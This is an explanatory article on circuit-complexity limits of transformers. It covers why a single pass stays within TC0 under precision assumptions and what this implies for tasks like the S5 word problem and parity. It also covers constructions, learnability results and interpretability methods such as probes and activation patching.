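# Circuit-complexity limits on transformers and what language models do in practice

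## Transformers, circuits and the apparent conflict

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Circuit complexity is the branch of theoretical computer science that classifies problems by the size and depth of the circuits of logic gates that solve them. Since about 2020, researchers have used it to work out which problems a transformer can solve, however well it is trained. If a widely held conjecture is true, a transformer that must answer at once cannot keep track of five objects through an arbitrarily long sequence of rearrangements. This limit seems to conflict with what language models do in practice. They answer questions about who holds what at the end of a story, predict what a program will print, and produce proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

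### A single pass through a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the model's computation in the form that the theorems use. The input layer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position in the text. A series of layers then updates the vectors at all positions. Each layer consists of attention and a feedforward block.

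Attention moves information between positions. The layer computes three new vectors from the vector at each position, called the query, the key and the value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key, divided by a constant, gives a score for that pair. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and each position receives the weighted average of the values. In models that generate text, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. A layer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel and adds up their outputs.

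The feedforward block works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, adds constants, sets negative numbers to zero, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds constants again.

Neither part overwrites the vector that it receives. Each adds its output to it:

y = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

new x = y + feedforward(y)

The vector at a token is therefore a running sum of its starting value and everything the layers have added so far. Researchers who study the internals of trained networks call this sum the residual stream, and later layers can use what earlier layers added to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into the next token. A single pass is one run through the layers, which produces one token.

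A longer text has more vectors, and attention covers more positions, but the number of layers stays the same. A model with 80 layers applies 80 rounds of updates whether the input is a ten-word question or a novel. Each layer updates all positions in parallel using the previous layer's output, so a result that first appears in layer 40 cannot return to layer 10 during the same pass. It can reach layer 10 only through an output token, which the model appends to its input and reads on the next pass.

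### Boolean circuits and three classes of problem

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that turns a string of bits into one answer bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The wires never loop back. The size of a circuit is the number of its gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that do not depend on one another can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence.

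A circuit has a fixed number of inputs. To handle inputs of every length, theorists use a circuit family, which has one circuit for each length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. This definition alone allows families that solve problems no computer program can solve. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, give the example of strings over a single symbol. These strings differ only in length, so each circuit can have the right answer for its length built in. Theorists usually exclude such families by requiring uniformity, which means that one simple procedure must be able to generate the circuit for every length.

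Three classes of problem matter for transformers. The smallest, AC0, contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. Polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. Theorists proved in the early 1980s that parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, lies outside AC0. A rough intuition is that a single 0 determines the output of a large AND gate and a single 1 determines the output of a large OR gate, whereas changing any bit of a string changes its parity.

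TC0 has the same limits on depth and size but adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. If some of the inputs are constants, a majority gate can test whether at least k of the n bits are 1, so the circuit can count. To compute parity, the circuit tests in parallel, for every odd number k, whether the string has at least k ones but not at least k + 1, and an OR gate combines the results. The depth does not depend on the length of the string. Integer multiplication is also in TC0 but not in AC0. The school method reduces it to adding many shifted copies of one number, and TC0 circuits can add many numbers at once.

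NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth that grows as the logarithm of n. The output of a circuit of depth d can depend on at most 2 to the power d input bits, so the answer can depend on the whole input only if the depth is at least logarithmic. The standard example is the S5 word problem, which is to find the final order of five objects after a sequence of rearrangements. In the formal version, the task is only to decide whether the final order equals the starting order. Someone who reads the sequence from left to right needs to remember only the current order, which is one of 120 possibilities. A circuit needs fewer than one step per rearrangement because it can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, so that 1,024 of them become 512, then 256, and one remains after ten rounds. Each round takes a fixed number of gate levels, so the problem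 is in NC1.

David Barrington proved in 1989 that the S5 word problem is complete for NC1. AC0 circuits can translate every other problem in NC1 into it, so if TC0 circuits could solve the S5 problem, they could solve every problem in NC1.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and an unproved assumption

The terms "lower bound" and "upper bound" cause confusion because the two fields use them in opposite ways. In circuit complexity, a lower bound is a proof that a problem needs at least a certain circuit size or depth. For example, parity needs more than AC0 allows. Work on transformers bounds their expressiveness, the set of functions that an architecture can compute with some setting of its weights, whether or not training finds that setting. As Strobl and colleagues use the terms, a lower bound shows what transformers can do and an upper bound shows what they cannot. The central theorem is an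 upper bound showing that, under an assumption about numerical precision, a transformer can compute nothing outside TC0 in a single pass.

Proving that a single pass cannot solve the S5 word problem requires both that upper bound on transformers and a lower bound on the problem, namely that no TC0 circuits solve it. Researchers have proved the upper bound. The lower bound would follow if NC1 is larger than TC0, which most complexity theorists believe, but *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes this as a fundamental open problem. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) noted that researchers lacked strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth three. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it is even unknown whether TC0 contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

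One limit proved without relying on a conjecture is that the permanent of a matrix, a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs, lies outside uniform TC0. However, few people expect a language model to compute permanents of large matrices in a single pass, and most impossibility results about everyday-looking tasks rest on the unproved assumption.

The exponential time hypothesis, another assumption of this kind, holds roughly that for some problems no method does much better than trying nearly every possible answer. Hundreds of studies rely on it. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved it. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that three computer scientists, including the two who proposed the hypothesis, are helping to organize an independent review. Nothing comparable has happened to the belief that NC1 exceeds TC0,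 but much work also relies on that assumption.

The AI-written results that have attracted the most attention do not settle the matter in the other direction either. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of manuscripts as of October 7, lists 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science, and none has a title describing a separation of TC0 from NC1. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which states that polynomial-size circuits of addition and multiplication gates cannot compute the permanent (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). These algebraic circuits are a different model from the threshold circuits that bound transformers.

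Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports a further claim, this one about Boolean circuits. Two researchers found an argument in a long OpenAI preprint that any Boolean circuit that checks a list for duplicates needs slightly more than linear size. Other specialists have yet to confirm it. Even if they do, the result would not separate TC0 from NC1, because a constant-depth circuit can compare all pairs in the list at once, which puts the problem in TC0.

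### The apparent conflict

If NC1 is larger than TC0, a single pass of a transformer cannot solve the S5 word problem on inputs of every length. Yet the problem resembles things that language models seem to do all the time. Strobl and colleagues point out that a phrase such as "the child of the enemy of Ann" has a similar structure, because each relation maps one set of people to another and the reader has to compose the relations. A story in which characters trade possessions is a sequence of rearrangements, and so is a program that swaps the values of its variables.

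The contrast is sharper in mathematics, where OpenAI has claimed a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two matrices grows with their size, is 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected a proof of any value above 2 to be much easier than a proof that P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. It seems odd that a system capable of such a proof would be unable to follow a shell game.

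The theorem does not formally contradict what language models are observed to do. It concerns a transformer with one fixed setting of the weights, which must give the right answer on every input, at every length, in one pass. In practice, language models are observed on inputs of limited length, most of them ordinary, and often answer after many passes. Writing a proof of several pages, for example, takes thousands of tokens, and so thousands of passes.

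The theory considers inputs of every length, although every real model has a maximum. Strobl and colleagues defend this on two grounds. With a fixed maximum, every problem becomes a finite list of cases, and the distinctions between complexity classes disappear. The maximum also keeps rising, and they give GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000 tokens as an example. They add that theoretical limits seem to matter at modest lengths too, citing 2020 experiments in which transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 bits. This is weak evidence for the TC0 limit, because parity is in TC0 and the limit therefore cannot explain the failure, whereas training can fail to find a function even when the model can express it.

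Five explanations could reconcile the theorems with what models do. More than one may apply to the same task.

1. The inputs are short enough for the model's depth. The pairing method above needs ten rounds for 1,024 rearrangements, and a model with dozens of layers may have room for ten rounds. If this is right, accuracy should hold up to some length and then fall, and deeper models should get further.

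2. The task lies inside the limit after all. Checking whether brackets match looks like a job for step-by-step memory, but with one kind of bracket it reduces to counting. At every point in the string, the closing brackets so far must not outnumber the opening ones, and at the end the two totals must be equal. A threshold circuit can check all the points at once. For tasks like this there was never a conflict.

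3. The model uses a heuristic that works on common inputs. In most stories about a hidden object, the object may be in the place that the text mentioned last. A model that relies on this pattern will do well on typical stories and badly on equally short ones that break it.

4. Written steps add computation. When a model writes intermediate results before it answers, each new token brings another pass, and with enough of them the TC0 limit no longer applies. Accuracy should then drop when the model has to answer immediately.

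5. The model fails when someone tests it hard. Fluent performance on a few examples can hide a high error rate on random ones, in which case the theorem and the behaviour agree.

### Looking inside with probes and activation patching

Accuracy alone is often not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. A model that answers every short test correctly might be combining rearrangements in pairs, or it might be using a heuristic that happens to work on the test inputs. Researchers therefore also examine activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs, including the contents of the residual stream. Two of their methods are probes and activation patching.

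Suppose a text describes a game with three cups and a coin under the left one. A player swaps the left and middle cups, then the middle and right cups. The text ends with "The coin is now under the cup on the", and the correct next word is "right".

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some quantity from a model's activations. Here the researcher would run the model on several thousand such games, save the residual stream at the final token after, say, layer 20, and train the classifier to predict the coin's position from those vectors alone. If the classifier is right on 95% of new games, where guessing would give about a third, then information about the coin's position is present at layer 20, but the model may not use it. The vector might also store only the list of swaps, and a powerful enough classifier could learn to work out the coin's position from that list.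 Researchers therefore keep probes simple, often no more than a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, though a simple probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in a vector. The researcher writes a second game that differs from the first in one word, so that the last instruction is to swap the left and right cups. The coin, which the first swap put in the middle, stays there, and the correct answer is "middle". The researcher runs the model on the first game and saves the vector at the final token after layer 20. The researcher then runs the model on the second game, replaces the vector at the same token and layer with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers continue. If the answer changes from "middle" to "right", later layers depend on something in the saved vector.

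Establishing what that something is takes more work, because the saved vector carries over every difference between the two games, including the changed word. Later layers might be receiving the coin's position, or only the last instruction, from which they still have to work out the position. If the replacement changes nothing, the result is also ambiguous, because later layers can get the same information from earlier tokens that the researcher left alone. A researcher can narrow down the model's method by repeating the replacement at other layers and tokens, and on longer games. A model that updates the coin's position swap by swap should hold the current position at each instruction in turn, and should need more layers for each further swap. If the model instead combines swaps in pairs, it should hold the joint effect of neighbouring instructions before it holds the position of any coin,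 and doubling the number of swaps should require only one more round of combining.

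## How the limit is proved and what it assumes

To prove that a single pass stays inside TC0, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, take an arbitrary transformer with a fixed number of layers and build, for each input length, a threshold circuit that gives the same output. The number of gates grows polynomially with the input length, and the depth stays constant. Every function the transformer computes is therefore in TC0, whatever its weights are.

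The main assumption is log precision. If the input has n tokens, the vector at each position takes up at most c log n bits, where the constant c may be large but does not depend on n. For 1,024 tokens and c = 2, that is 20 bits. Ten bits are enough to store the index of any position, but 20 cannot store the whole input, so the model has to spread its work over many positions.

### From layers to gates

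Most operations in a transformer take only one or a few vectors as input. A vector of 20 bits has about a million possible values. In general, a vector of c log n bits, where n is the input length, has n^c possible values. This number is polynomial in n, so a polynomial-size circuit can compute any function of the vector with a lookup table. The table has one AND gate for each possible value, which outputs 1 only if the input is exactly that value. The gate for 101 receives the first and third bits directly and the second through a NOT gate. Each output bit has an OR gate connected to the AND gates for all the values that should make that bit 1. The circuit has depth three whatever the function is, so the same construction works for multiplication, the exponential function inside softmax and an entire feedforward block.

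Attention also adds up contributions from all n positions, and a lookup table for this sum would be too large. In the example, the contributions contain 20,480 bits in all, so the table would need 2 to the power 20,480 gates. The circuit therefore needs majority gates for this step. Each contribution is a floating-point number, meaning a whole number multiplied by a power of two. The circuit multiplies them all by the same large power of two to make them whole numbers, adds these exactly, and rounds the total to the permitted number of bits. In the example, the scaled numbers are about 2,000 bits long. In general their length is polynomial in n, and threshold circuits of constant depth can add n such numbers at once.

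One layer then becomes a stack of five smaller circuits, where a stands for the depth of the circuit that adds n numbers:

1. A lookup table computes the attention score for each pair of positions (depth 3).
2. An adding circuit computes the total of the scores, by which softmax divides (depth a).
3. A lookup table multiplies each position's vector by its share of the total (depth 3).
4. An adding circuit sums the results (depth a).
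5. A lookup table applies the feedforward block and adds its output to the running sum (depth 3).

The circuit does this for all heads and positions in parallel, so a longer input adds gates but no depth. The input layer adds another three levels, so a transformer of L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)L. For a model with 80 layers, the depth is 723 + 160a at every input length.

The proof depends on each layer handling all positions in parallel. It hardly depends on the transformer's other details, because the lookup tables can represent any function of short inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff, because the same parallelism makes training at very large scale practical.

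The translation from transformers to circuits doesn't show that a transformer can compute everything in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal prove a partial converse: a transformer with 2d layers can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d if the input includes a description of that circuit. Without that description, the number of operations is a likely obstacle, because an attention head compares about n² pairs of positions, while a TC0 circuit may have n¹⁰ gates or more. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) prove that transformers can compute exactly the functions in TC0 when enough blank symbols follow the input, and conjecture that they can't compute all of them otherwise.

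### One procedure for all the circuits

The argument so far shows that a suitable circuit exists for each length. To show that the circuits form a uniform family, Merrill and Sabharwal describe a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, that writes out the circuit for length n using about log n bits of working memory. This memory can hold a fixed number of counters, which track the current layer, pair of positions and row of a lookup table. For each row, the machine computes the value of the function and prints the wiring. This step also assumes that the machine can compute the attention scores and the feedforward block within the same memory limit, which is true for ordinary arithmetic on short numbers.

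A later paper, *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022), makes the uniformity stricter. It shows that for every log-precision transformer, there is a sentence in a simple logic that is true of exactly the strings the transformer accepts. The sentence can refer to the symbol at a position, compare positions, and use the phrases "for every position", "for some position" and "for at least half of the positions". An example is "At least half of the positions hold a b". One finite sentence covers strings of every length, so the answers can't be specified separately for each length. The paper also shows that the outcome of an entire pass equals one bit of the result of a single integer division, and that a much weaker procedure can write down the two numbers to divide from the input.

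*The Parallelism Tradeoff* needed an unproved assumption to show that transformers cannot compute the permanent. The stricter uniformity removes the need for that assumption. Eric Allender showed in 1999 that the permanent lies outside TC0 under the stricter kind of uniformity, and the logical version places transformers inside that smaller class.

### Fixed precision and very high precision

Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, so on very long inputs log precision gives the transformer more bits per number than real hardware does. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with fixed precision, a single pass computes nothing outside AC0. Such a model cannot decide whether most bits are 1, or solve the S5 word problem, on inputs of every length. Neither claim rests on a conjecture. For the S5 problem, if each 1 in a string stands for a swap of the same two objects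 and each 0 stands for no change, the final order equals the starting order exactly when the number of 1s is even. An AC0 circuit for the S5 problem would therefore compute parity, which no AC0 circuit can do.

The class is smaller because a fixed-precision model loses the ability to count. To find the proportion of 1s in a string of length n, an attention head gives every position the same weight, 1/n. When n is large enough, 1/n rounds to zero and the head receives nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate where this happens for common number formats. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wide range, a head can attend evenly to about 2 to the power 134 tokens. The limit is 2 to the power 26, or about 67 million, in the ordinary 16-bit format, and only 2,048 in an 8-bit format. The context windows of current models, such as the 256,000 tokens Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example, are well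 below both 16-bit limits and far above the 8-bit one.

However, these figures only measure when a weight becomes zero, and accuracy drops much earlier. Numbers in bfloat16 have eight significant bits, so a head that stores the proportion of 1s in this format cannot distinguish 500 ones in 1,000 from 501.

*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) determines exactly what one kind of fixed-precision transformer can compute. The transformer uses softmax attention, each position attends only to strictly earlier ones, and the input vectors contain no information about position. A finite automaton is a device that reads a string symbol by symbol and moves between a fixed number of states. The transformer can recognize exactly the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognize without ever returning to a state it has left. Such an automaton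 can check that an "a" occurs somewhere before a "b", but not that a string consists only of repeated () pairs, because after each pair it would have to return to the state in which no bracket is open.

They also trained transformers of this kind on twelve sets of strings with up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. On the five sets inside the predicted class, the best training run reached 100% accuracy. On the seven outside it, the best runs reached between 52% and 90%, with 88% for the alternating brackets. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, reached 100% on all twelve.

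The results match the theory strikingly well, but limited precision cannot explain the transformers' failures. Li and Cotterell point out that 32-bit numbers let a head attend evenly across the whole of each string. The experiment is better evidence about length generalization, the ability to be correct on inputs longer than those seen in training. For languages outside the class, the rules the transformers learned did not work on longer strings, even where the arithmetic allowed rules that would have.

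Fixed precision does not correspond to a single complexity class either. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) find in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* that the rounding rule and the order in which a model adds numbers change what attention can retain. Ordinary left-to-right floating-point addition supports more kinds of memory than the modified softmax attention they compare it with.

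*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) proves that transformers remain in TC0 even when the number of bits of precision grows as any fixed power of n, rather than as log n. The lookup tables would be too large at that precision, so Chiang instead uses known threshold circuits for multiplication and division, and computes the exponential function from the first terms of its power series. Addition also needs a new method, because scaling numbers with such large exponents to whole numbers would make them exponentially long. The circuit sorts the numbers into blocks of similar magnitude, separated by wide gaps, and adds each block exactly. The block with the largest total determines the result, unless that total is exactly halfway between two representable numbers. Then the sign of the next largest block determines which way to round.

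Chiang also proves a version that limits the error of the final output instead of the precision. It covers softmax transformers that calculate with exact real numbers, if the margin by which they accept or reject an input shrinks no faster than 2^(−p(n)) for some polynomial p. Chiang acknowledges that this much precision is far beyond anything practical, but the result shows that the TC0 limit is not caused by rounding numbers to log n bits.

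### Attention, depth and the other assumptions

Theorists often replace softmax with simpler rules. Under unique hard attention, each position reads only from the position with the highest score. The model then computes no sum over positions, and according to Kolaitis and Sengupta it stays within AC0 even if its numbers are arbitrary fractions. Under average hard attention, all positions that tie for the highest score share the weight equally. A head can then count by giving every position the same score and taking an average, so the limit is TC0 again. Chiang's proof for this rule needs no rounding if the weights are fractions and the model omits layer normalization, which rescales each vector. A sum over n positions can make the numbers up to n times longer, but their length remains polynomial when the number of layers is fixed.

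Svete and colleagues test how much such modelling choices matter when the transformer has enough blank symbols to solve every problem in a complexity class. In this setting, softmax and average hard attention are equivalent. Widening the vectors adds no power once they have enough bits to tell the positions apart, and neither does increasing precision beyond log n bits. It does matter whether precision is fixed or grows with the input, and how many layers the model applies. All of these classes remain upper bounds for transformers without the blank symbols.

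The depth of the circuit is proportional to the number of layers, so if that number grows with the length of the input, the circuit no longer has constant depth and the proof fails. Growth with the logarithm of the length is already enough to solve the S5 problem. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies models whose depth and width both grow in this way, so its positive results do not conflict with the TC0 theorem.

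The proof also fails, for a similar reason, when a model writes out intermediate steps. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a model that reads its own earlier output falls outside their setup. Each new token depends on the previous pass, so a circuit for the whole run has to stack one copy of the single-pass circuit per token, and its depth grows with the number of tokens.

The assumption that a single model serves every length matters less. Svete and colleagues also consider families with a different transformer for each length, whose width and precision may grow polynomially with length, as long as one simple procedure can construct them all. With a constant number of layers, these families stay in TC0. The limit would therefore still apply if a laboratory built a wider model for every longer context window, using a fixed procedure and the same number of layers.

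### What "cannot" depends on

Most claims that a transformer cannot solve some problem also depend on the unproved assumption that the problem lies outside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal list several such problems and the assumption each requires, and Chiang adds evaluating Boolean formulas. In the table, P stands for the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP for those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time.

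| Task that a log-precision transformer cannot perform in one pass at every length | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|
| Compute the permanent | None |
| Solve the S5 word problem, or evaluate a Boolean formula | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Solve systems of linear equations, or decide whether a given context-free grammar generates a given string | TC0 ≠ P |
| Decide whether some assignment of values makes a logical formula true | TC0 ≠ NP |

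The assumption behind the S5 limit is the strongest of the three. NC1 is part of P, and P is part of NP, so a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would settle the other two cases as well. If someone proved that TC0 equals NC1, the argument against following a shuffle would fail, but the argument about linear equations might still hold.

Chiang's example shows that two tasks on the same formula can fall on different sides of the limit. A transformer can check that the brackets match in a formula such as (0 and not 1) or (not 0 and 1). But evaluating such formulas as true or false is complete for NC1, so if TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer can do it in a single pass for formulas of every length.

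Barrington and colleagues proved in 1992 that every problem a finite automaton can solve is either complete for NC1 or belongs to ACC0, a class of constant-depth circuits with extra gates that test whether the number of 1s is a multiple of some fixed number. Chiang observes that transformers with average hard attention and suitable position information can solve all of these problems that are in ACC0. Under the same assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1, they can't solve any of the NC1-complete ones.

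All three assumptions in the table remain open. It is also unknown whether TC0 is smaller than the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory, which Kolaitis and Sengupta place between TC0 and P.

Proving limits on transformers directly, without going through TC0, would also be hard. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a result by Chen, Peng and Wu that a limit on transformers in which every position can attend to every other would imply a limit on constant-depth circuits built from symmetric gates. The output of a symmetric gate depends only on how many of its inputs are 1. One of the main techniques for proving limits on circuits does not work on these gates, and Kolaitis and Sengupta write that proving such a limit would be a breakthrough.

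Merrill and Sabharwal propose using transformers to gather evidence on whether NC1-complete problems are in TC0. If a transformer trained on such a problem generalized perfectly to harder instances, that would be weak evidence that the problem is in TC0, because every test covers a limited range of lengths. A failure would be even weaker evidence that it isn't, because training may have missed a solution that exists.

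### Why no single length is excluded

Suppose that TC0 ≠ NC1. The theorem then implies this statement about the S5 problem:

For every transformer, there is an input on which it gives the wrong answer.

The following statement is also true:

For every length N, there is a transformer that gives the right answer on all inputs up to length N.

The two are compatible because each maximum input length can have a transformer that works for it, even though no single transformer works for every length. The theorem applies to a transformer that is fixed before the input is chosen. In practice, the maximum length is known before anyone builds the model.

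The second statement holds for any problem with a yes-or-no answer, because there are only finitely many inputs up to length N and a circuit can store the answers in a lookup table. A transformer can do the same. One attention layer copies each token into its own slot of a very wide vector at the last position, and the feedforward block has one unit for each input whose answer is "yes". This model is useless in practice, since it could need about 10^30 units for strings of 100 bits. But it shows that a theorem of this kind can rule out a problem at a fixed length only if it also limits the size of the model.

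Much smaller circuits can solve the S5 problem. Seven bits can represent an order of five objects, so a lookup table with three levels of gates, including at most 16,384 AND gates, can combine two rearrangements into one. Eighteen rounds of pairing combine 262,144 rearrangements, about one for every token in a context window of 256,000, and take 54 levels of gates. The circuit that simulates an 80-layer transformer has more than 723 levels. The depth limit in the proof therefore doesn't rule out an 80-layer model following a shuffle as long as its context window. The model may still be unable to do so, because the simulating circuit may be far more powerful than the transformer.

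Merrill and Sabharwal likewise caution, in general terms, that their negative results are asymptotic and that transformers may solve these problems easily when n is small. If TC0 ≠ NC1, each model must fail on the S5 problem at infinitely many lengths. If it failed at only finitely many, lookup tables could correct those cases and the problem would be in TC0. But the theorem does not give the length at which a model first fails, and it requires only one wrong answer at each failing length.

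## Parity, addition and multiplication

Parity, addition and multiplication are all in TC0, so the limit on a single pass gives no reason to expect a transformer to fail at any of them. Transformers still have trouble with them. Training on parity usually fails. Language models add short numbers well, but apparently not by the method children learn in school. A small transformer trained on products of four-digit numbers learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never learned the four middle digits. These cases depend less on expressiveness than on learnability, which is whether training finds weights that compute the function.

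### A transformer that computes parity

Hahn (2020), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved two results that seemed to show that transformers cannot compute parity. The first concerns hard attention, in which each head reads from only one position. Every hard-attention transformer, whatever its weights, makes mistakes on parity once the strings are long enough. The proof fixes some of the input bits so that the heads read mostly from those. At least one of the remaining bits then has no effect on the output, so the output cannot always match the parity, which changes whenever any single bit is flipped.

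The second result covers softmax attention. In a fixed transformer, attention scores stay within a fixed range, so on an input of n tokens no position's weight is much larger than 1/n. Changing one token therefore changes the final output by at most a constant divided by n. But changing one bit reverses the parity, so the outputs for odd and even strings must get closer as the strings get longer. The model may still classify every string correctly, but its confidence approaches 50%.

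Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a softmax transformer that is right at every length. It has two layers, two heads per layer and vectors of nine numbers. A marker token at position 0 precedes the string. The vector at position i contains i/n, where n is the number of tokens including the marker, and a number that is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. The string 10110 has three 1s, and with the marker n is 6. The model handles it as follows:

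1. A head in the first layer attends equally to all positions, which gives the proportion of 1s, 3/6.
2. The feedforward block at each position compares this proportion with i/n. They match only at position 3, where the block writes 1/6. It writes 0 everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions. The model subtracts the second head's result from the first's. Since the only nonzero entry is at an odd position, the difference is positive and the answer is "odd".

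The method marks the position whose number equals the count of 1s, so the model only has to determine whether that position is odd or even.

Chiang and Cholak ran this transformer on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and it made no mistakes. Its confidence falls as the strings get longer, as Hahn's second result requires. When n is even, the size of the final score is 2 tanh(c)/n², where c controls how strongly the two heads prefer their positions. With c = 1, the model gives the right answer a probability of about 51% on a string of 5 bits and 50.00004% on a string of 999.

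Layer normalization can enlarge such a tiny score because it divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries. The model can then be confident at every input length if the formula has no other terms. Actual implementations add a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero, which makes confidence decline again as inputs get longer.

The construction also needs position vectors that depend on the length of the whole string, which is not available in advance to a model that reads from left to right. Later constructions avoided this but relied on other unusual features, such as hard attention or layer normalization without the constant. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a construction that avoids these features as well but needs two more layers. This four-layer transformer uses softmax attention, needs no layer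 normalization, and works whether or not positions can attend to later ones. An architecture close to those in use can therefore express parity.

### Why training misses parity

Chiang and Cholak also tried to train a transformer with the same number of layers and heads as their construction, but neither it nor any of the many variants they tried learned parity. Changing a single weight in the working construction shows why. This weight scales the proportion of 1s, and its correct value is 1. At 1.002, the next step processes a string with 500 ones as if it had 501, so the answer is wrong. As the weight moves away from 1, the loss, which measures the model's error, rises and falls rapidly. Training adjusts the weights by following the local slope of the loss, and here that slope almost never points towards the solution.

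Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that every transformer that computes parity is fragile in this way on long inputs. Their explanation uses average sensitivity. A function's sensitivity on a string is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped, and its average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings of length n. For strings of 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 101 for parity and 1 for the function that returns the first bit. For majority, which is true when a string has more 1s than 0s, it is about 8, because one bit matters only when the two totals are almost equal. The average sensitivity of majority grows like the square root of n.

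Hahn and Rofin then measure how sharp a solution is. They add a tiny random change to all the weights and take the expected squared change in the output. For a transformer that outputs +1 or −1, they prove that on very long inputs

sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity)/n − (a term that shrinks exponentially with the model's width).

For parity, the ratio on the right is 1. The squared change is 1 if the output moves from +1 or −1 to 0, where it carries no information about the answer. For majority, the ratio shrinks towards zero and the theorem imposes no limit.

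The reason is that attention averages over its inputs. Each bit contributes about 1/n to the average, so a bit can reverse the output only if later steps amplify its contribution. This amplification must come from large weights or from layer normalization dividing by a number close to zero. The denominator gets that small only when the entries of a vector are nearly equal, and a small change to the weights destroys this near-equality. A solution for parity is therefore a narrow minimum of the loss, and nearby weights compute functions that are much less sensitive to single bits. This also explains poor length generalization, because even if training gets very close to a solution that works at every length, the remaining error in the weights is enough to make the answers wrong on longer strings.

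To test the theory, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of fixed lengths from 4 to 30 bits. The sharpness of the parity solutions rose steadily with length, while that of the majority and first-bit solutions was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. At 25 bits, averaged over 39 successful runs, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero. Some transformers did learn parity at these short, fixed lengths, so the claim that transformers cannot learn it is too strong.

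The paper acknowledges gaps in its theory. The theory describes the shape of the loss but not the path training takes through it. It is also asymptotic, and it covers transformers in which every position can attend to every other, whereas language models attend only to earlier positions.

Average sensitivity also explains why parity needs at least two layers. Kozachinskiy and colleagues observe that in a one-layer transformer, once the last bit is fixed, each number a head produces is a ratio of two weighted sums of the other bits. The model's yes-or-no answer depends on a fixed combination of polynomial inequalities in these sums. Functions of this form have an average sensitivity of at most roughly the square root of n, so one layer cannot compute parity. Chiang and Cholak's construction uses two layers, which is therefore the minimum. One layer can compute majority, whose average sensitivity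 is close to this limit.

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) study how much of the space of possible weights computes each function. They count strings with sensitivity zero, where flipping any one bit leaves the answer unchanged. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has many such strings at every sufficiently large length. Parity has none, so the weights that compute it make up a share of exactly zero. The theorem does not rule out a positive share for majority, which has exponentially many such strings, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that its share is positive.

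This result is weaker evidence about parity than it appears. The first-bit function also has no string with sensitivity zero, so the theorem excludes it too, yet transformers learn it easily at moderate lengths. The theorem only applies to long inputs. For a model with the dimensions of LLaMA 7B, which is 4,096 numbers wide and 32 layers deep, it guarantees about N^59 strings of sensitivity zero among the 2^N strings of length N. Below about 535 bits, N^59 is larger than 2^N, so the guarantee cannot hold. The lack of zero-sensitivity strings therefore cannot explain why training fails on parity at 50 bits and succeeds on the first bit.

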